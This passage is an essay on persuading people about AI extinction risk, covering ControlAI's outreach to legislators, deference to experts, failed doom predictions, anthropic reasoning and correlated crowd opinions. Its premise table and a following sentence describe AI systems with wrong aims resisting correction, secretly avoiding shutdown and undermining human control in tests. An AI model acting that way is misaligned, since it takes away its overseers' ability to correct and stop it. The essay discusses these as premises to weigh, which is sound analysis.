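Nearly all the evidence on persuading legislators comes from campaigners. García Martínez's group, ControlAI, briefs politicians one at a time and asks them to sign a statement. She reported that one in three UK lawmakers agreed, and ControlAI says the share has since risen to about one in two.

The most detailed account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. They report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians briefed went on to sign, excluding those who signed without a meeting. The rise from one in three could reflect a better pitch, more news about AI or the reassurance of seeing colleagues' names on the list.

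The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders have called extinction risk a global priority and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A politician could agree with all of that and still think extinction very unlikely, so a signature doesn't prove that the politician expects a catastrophe.

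lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rank it at or near the top for speed of recruitment, but the ranking depends on which legislators one counts. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on European Union membership, signed up 87 members of the House of Commons in about a year. ControlAI signed up 125 legislators in 16 months, but 32 of them sit in the devolved legislatures and nearly half of the rest in the House of Lords, which leaves fewer than 50 from the Commons. The People's Pledge had advantages, though, including a sympathetic press and a cause that most voters already supported, while ControlAI started with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject.

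ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. At the time of their analysis, lgonza and a co-author put the total at 18 members of Congress, plus staff from more than 90 offices, so most briefings probably reached aides.

ControlAI could test its advice by choosing at random which politicians see the list of signatories before hearing the argument. If 160 meetings were split evenly and about half of the politicians signed, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points, so a single campaign could detect only a large advantage from showing the list first.

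### The evidence for each audience

| Audience | What the evidence supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Interested newcomers | A talk that includes counterarguments raises estimates of the risk straight afterwards | Whether the change lasts, and whether sceptical graduates respond |
| AI researchers | They prefer technical texts by their peers, and many say a long conversation affected them | Whether experiments on real AI systems persuade them more than arguments do |
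| General public | Catastrophe stories raise concern, while jobs and children seem better reasons to act | Whether any of the messages leads to action |
| Legislators | Many who accept a briefing will publicly support regulation | Whether famous names persuade them more than the argument alone |

None of these studies shows whether graduates and non-graduates respond differently to the same warning. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss differences by age, sex, parenthood and vote, but not by education. The quickest way to find out may be to reanalyse the Zurich experiments, because Hoes and Gilardi have published their data. If those data include education, anyone could check whether the catastrophe headlines affected graduates less. An equal effect on both groups would count against the idea that education teaches people to dismiss dramatic claims.

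## How much weight either judgement deserves

Studies of persuasion record whether people changed their minds, but not whether they were right to. Someone who hears the alignment argument for the first time may look to other people's reactions for help with that. Suppose Daniel, the invented dentist who told a pollster that extinction was "somewhat likely", hears the whole argument from a patient. His university friends dismiss it and most of his neighbours accept it. (Real graduates and non-graduates differ much less than this.)

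An opinion is evidence only to the extent that people would be less likely to hold it if the facts were different. For a friend who dismisses the argument, Bayes' rule gives:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of dismissal if the danger is serious ÷ chance of dismissal if it is not)*

Suppose Daniel starts with a 10% chance that the danger is serious. A friend who has studied the subject might have an 80% chance of dismissing the argument if the danger were not serious and a 20% chance if it were. That friend's dismissal should lower Daniel's estimate to about 3%. Another friend laughs at anything that sounds like science fiction, and might have an 80% chance of dismissing the argument if the danger were not serious and a 70% chance if it were. If Daniel heard only this second friend's dismissal, his estimate should fall to about 9%.

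### The case for deference

Some writers think Daniel should rely on other people's opinions far more than on his own. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, imagines two equally competent people, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After they share all their reasons, Adam puts the chance at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them, and so would say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice have no better reason to favour themselves, so they should say 60% too. On this view, a person who disagrees with an expert should move nearly all the way to the expert's view, as someone with a sundial should accept the time on an atomic clock. If the experts disagree, nobody should be confident of any answer.

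Nick Beckstead treats informed opinion as a starting point that further evidence can overturn. In *Common sense as a prior*, he recommends believing what a broad range of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. To avoid choosing only people who share our blind spots, he recommends using signs of trustworthiness that many others would accept, such as academic or business success. He roughly suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent.

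This may be the most direct argument for taking the educated elite's scepticism seriously, but it depends on what such people would think after seeing the evidence. If Daniel's friends have only read a headline, he doesn't yet know what they would think. Beckstead suggests finding out by trying to convince them, which is different from beating them in a debate. The world's cleverest creationist could out-argue an ordinary student who accepts evolution, but that should hardly change the student's mind. Beckstead admits that his method works less well on religion and politics, where people are often unwilling to weigh arguments carefully. If AI becomes more partisan, the method will work less well on AI too.

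Daniel also has to decide which experts to ask. Lewis gives the example of asking in the early 1940s whether vastly more powerful explosives were possible. Explosives experts would generally have said no, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have said yes. Specialists' views can also mislead because of who chooses to enter the field. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but Lewis discounts this because believers are more likely to become philosophers of religion. The same kind of selection may affect AI safety researchers. A post called *ingroup deference* similarly argues that if the effective altruism movement's beliefs on a question were unusual from the start, its members have a reason to move back towards outsiders' beliefs.

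Even if Daniel deferred strictly, he would not reach his friends' conclusion. His estimate would fall roughly between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI researchers' median of 5%, and he would have little confidence in any exact number. Ben Landau-Taylor argues in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) that researchers' predictions about superhuman AI provide no evidence of when it will arrive. If the same is true of their predictions about extinction, the surveys can't support either a high estimate or a reassuringly low one.

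### Arguments one cannot refute

Daniel may find no fault in the patient's argument and still feel that he shouldn't believe it. Scott Alexander defends this reaction in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in a way that professional historians reject, and found him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously right, until the replies to them convinced him again. He stopped switching sides only after reading other crackpots, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. Since they could not all be correct, he concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worthless in this field and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

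If a false argument sounds as convincing as a true one, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and hearing the argument should not change what anyone believes. Alexander thinks most people are right to refuse conclusions that sound strange, because otherwise any swindler could talk them into anything. He thinks clever people are more at risk, since they may never have met an argument beyond their ability and so never learned to be wary. This reverses the usual picture of a gullible public and a sceptical elite.

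Daniel can test his own judgement by reading the best case on each side. If each one convinces him until he reads the next, he should ignore how convinced he feels. But he would then have less expert agreement to rely on than Alexander did, because archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, whereas AI researchers disagree about catastrophe.

Alexander also concedes that only people who still let arguments persuade them can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false, as Chladni did with meteorites. Alexander's reasoning applies to persuasive talk in fields where the listener can't tell good arguments from bad. It is a much weaker reason to ignore a repeatable experiment.

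### Failed predictions of doom

Perhaps the simplest reason to doubt the alignment argument is that people have often predicted catastrophe and the world is still here. Landau-Taylor traces predictions of technological doom back to the First World War. In 1932 the former British prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air power. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of resources, pollution and nuclear winter. In Landau-Taylor's view, each popular fear begins with a sound argument that a disaster is possible, jumps without good reason to the claim that it is coming soon, and fades when people lose interest after waiting 20 or 30 years.

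Others count a wider range of past warnings. Ryan Briggs's version, as summarised in *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, includes predictions that gods would end the world. According to algon33 in *the doomers were right*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI catastrophe with old fears about coffee.

Daniel could turn such a record into a number with Laplace's rule of succession. If *n* predictions have all failed, and he began by thinking every success rate equally likely, the chance that the next one comes true is:

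*1 ÷ (n + 2)*

Landau-Taylor describes about eight technological predictions before AI, which would give a 10% chance. Adding a thousand religious ones would lower it to 0.1%. The estimate depends almost entirely on which predictions Daniel thinks resemble the alignment argument, and he can't decide that without looking at the argument. Some of the failures aren't final, since a nuclear war could still happen.

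The forecasters' confidence also matters. Suppose 20 careful people each warn of a different disaster and give it a 5% chance. Even if they are all right about the odds, the chance that none of the disasters happens is 36% (0.95²⁰). An unbroken record of failed warnings therefore discredits people who were certain much more than people who gave low odds. Landau-Taylor notes that careful thinkers usually state their caveats, which activists and journalists then leave out, so the failure of the popular version may be only weak evidence against the original.

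Some predictions also fail because people act on them. In Landau-Taylor's own account, most wealthy countries made industry clean up its waste in the 1970s, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. If warnings helped cause these changes, the failed predictions are a poor reason to ignore the next warning.

The record still justifies some suspicion of anyone who says doom is near, especially someone who has said so before. Landau-Taylor does not think the record can decide a particular case, and recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

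### What survivors can learn from surviving

A common reply to the base-rate argument is that nobody could observe a correct prediction of extinction, so every living person will find that all such predictions have failed, however dangerous the world is. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* concludes that, for all anyone knows, doomsday preachers may be good at predicting catastrophe. The idea comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which argues that people systematically underestimate how often disasters that would destroy all observers occur.

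Survivors can underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have killed them. Suppose a supervolcano has a 1 in 2 chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption. On planets where life survives, eruptions will have occurred in only about 1 period in 11, because life has died out on most planets with more eruptions. The true chance is 5.5 times the rate survivors observe.

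Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this calculation but shows that it leaves out half of the evidence. If eruptions were that common, life would probably have ended long ago, so survival is itself a sign that they are rare. Suppose observers look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which life survived:

| Chance of an eruption in each period | Chance of exactly one in 11 periods | Chance of surviving it | Chance of both |
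|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.54% | 10% | 0.054% |
| 1 in 11 | 38.6% | 10% | 3.9% |

The history is about 72 times as likely if eruptions are rare. The chance of survival is the same in both rows, so it cancels out, and the observers don't need to adjust the record for it.

Thomas also compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians will find that none has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence about their diet. If the researcher instead picks ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reach 100, that is evidence that the diet is healthy. Thomas decides which case is closer to humanity's by imagining a Martian watching the Earth from safety. The Martian could have seen life on Earth end, and would reasonably take its long survival as evidence of safety. People on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, so they should draw the same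 conclusion. Some philosophers would dispute this because they think a person's own existence is evidence about how many observers there are, but Thomas's position is more natural for ordinary estimates of risk.

The survivorship reply is even weaker for most of the predictions on Landau-Taylor's list, because survivors could have observed mass starvation in the 1970s or the ruin of European civilisation. Survivors could also observe near-misses for extinction, and one commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* notes that scientists know of few, if any.

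So the reply does little to defend failed prophets, but humanity's long survival is not much comfort about AI either. That survival is evidence about dangers that were present all along, and machines that could outwit people were not among them. Thomas discusses an estimate of natural extinction risk based on the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000.

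### A thousand opinions with one source

A large majority of Americans see some threat to humanity from AI. How much weight their numbers add to that judgement depends on whether their mistakes are independent. When they are, averaging many guesses works well because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Lewis points out that the average of 100 such guesses has an expected error about a tenth that of a single guess.

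Mistakes that people share do not cancel. Suppose that each person's error has the same variance σ² (a measure of how widely errors spread) and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. By a standard result in statistics:

*variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n*

For *m* independent people it would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the crowd is worth:

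*m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)*

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about ten.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

A crowd of any size is worth at most 1 ÷ *r* independent judges, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a million people are worth only ten. Expanding a crowd from one thousand to two thousand people who follow the same news would raise its worth from 9.9 judges to 9.96. Its worth would double if the second thousand's errors were unrelated to those of the first. Agreement between groups with different sources of information is therefore much better evidence than a bigger majority within one group.

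Nobody can measure *r* for opinions about extinction, because that would require knowing the true risk, but it is probably well above zero. Daniel's friends may all have read the same sceptical columnist, and his neighbours may have seen the same television report. AI researchers share textbooks and conferences, so a survey of 2,778 of them also provides far less evidence than 2,778 independent judgements would. A poll can have a small margin of error even when the whole public shares the same mistake, because the margin describes only how closely the sample matches the public.

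Deference makes matters worse if people hide it, because others then count the same opinion more than once. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and announces only the new figure. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, averages it with their two figures and also gets 60%. The three original impressions average 53%, and Charlie's figure is higher because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times. Likewise, another supporter who agrees with the CAIS statement only because Geoffrey Hinton signed it provides no additional evidence. Lewis suggests that people report their own impression separately from the conclusion they reach after considering everyone else's. A reader's comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes simulations of people guessing a cow's weight one after another, in which the crowd approached the right answer more slowly the more each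 person deferred to the average so far.

### Explaining a belief away

People on each side can try to debunk the other side's opinion by explaining why people hold it, without addressing whether AI is dangerous. They may say that elites dismiss the danger because worrying about killer robots is embarrassing or because AI is making them rich, or that the public accepts it because of films or distrust of technology companies. Landau-Taylor's claim that modern people have a strong appetite for stories of technological doom is another explanation of this kind.

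Such an explanation can make a belief less informative, but it can't show that the belief is false. A shareholder in an AI company has an obvious motive to say its products are safe, and they may still be safe. In the opening example, the well-informed friend had an 80% chance of dismissing the argument if the danger was not serious and a 20% chance if it was. Suppose Daniel learns that this friend owns shares in an AI company and would have a 70% chance of dismissing the argument even if it were correct. The dismissal is then weak evidence, and Daniel should raise his estimate from 3% to about 9%. He has no reason to go above the 10% he started with, because discovering that a witness is unreliable is not evidence for the opposite of what the witness said.

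An explanation of why people hold a view can have even this effect only if it is true of those people. Surveys give only weak or mixed support to explanations based on commercial interest, embarrassment or distrust. The explanation based on films has one point in its favour. Stories of robot uprisings date from 1920, before anyone had built an electronic computer, so the general idea can't have begun as a response to evidence about AI systems. The rise in concern among American liberals since 2023 might be a response to such evidence, but party politics and publicity could also explain it. If people became more worried after a well-documented failure of control, and less worried after a successful repair, their opinions would be more informative than a steady majority is.

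Lewis adds that anyone who debunks the experts must explain why he is better placed to judge. If ideology distorts the judgement of professional economists, it probably distorts that of amateurs too, and the professionals still know more economics. Even a strong bias rarely makes an opinion completely independent of the truth. A drug company wants favourable trial results, but it gets them more easily if the drug works. Daniel should therefore give less weight to opinions that people have a motive to hold, without treating them as worthless.

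### Judging the argument premise by premise

Since other people's overall verdicts tell Daniel so little, he can learn more by asking about parts of the argument. Lewis suggests a compromise in which a person works out for himself how the considerations fit together but defers to experts on how strong each one is. His example is early space travel. Astronomers and rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration a spacecraft would need. Whether space travel was possible then depended on whether a rocket could produce that acceleration, and astronomers were the wrong experts to ask because they had no special knowledge of rockets.

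The alignment argument can be divided in the same way. The table separately lists the assumption that developers will not repair a fault in time, which sceptics often reject.

| Premise | Who knows most about it | What should make a believer doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot reliably tell what a system will aim at | Researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems | A method that repeatedly finds aims which testers have hidden in a system |
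| Companies will build much more capable systems and let them act on their own | Company staff and forecasters | Several years of little progress, or strict limits that companies obey |
| A system with the wrong aims will resist correction | Researchers who run experiments on capable systems | Systems with faulty aims that accept shutdown even when they could secretly avoid it |
| Developers will not repair the fault in time | Safety engineers, regulators and company insiders | A long record of companies finding such faults and fixing them before release |
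| People will be unable to regain control | Specialists in computer security, defence and infrastructure | Realistic exercises in which defenders keep stopping a system with a head start |

Neither a degree nor membership of a majority by itself gives anyone special knowledge of these premises. The most relevant experts differ from premise to premise. A machine-learning researcher may know a great deal about the first and very little about the last, while the reverse may be true of a security specialist. Lay people know something about the fourth if they have watched an employer deal with a known fault under pressure to sell. How much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI is a question of values, on which technical experts have no special authority.

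Daniel can then give each premise a probability, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true, and multiply. If he chose 80%, 90%, 40%, 30% and 20% for the period up to 2100, the result would be about 1.7%. Fixing a date helps him avoid the jump from "possible" to "soon" that Landau-Taylor criticises. The product covers only this route to disaster, and multiplying many cautious guesses can make almost anything look unlikely, so the exact figure is less useful than seeing which premise it depends on. If new experiments persuaded Daniel to raise the third premise from 40% to 80%, his total would double to about 3.5%.

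He should decide what would change his mind before the results come in, because that makes them harder to explain away. For instance, the evidence from 2026 that AI systems can sometimes undermine human control in tests bears on the third premise, but much less on the fifth. Sceptics can use the same table to name the result that would make them accept a premise they now reject.

Lewis also describes a bet, which he credits to Pablo Stafforini, for people who disagree about how good an argument is. They pay an expert to read it. If the expert becomes significantly more convinced of the conclusion, the sceptic covers the fee, and otherwise the believer does. Daniel's patient could offer his friends such a bet on the fifth premise, with a computer security specialist as the reader.
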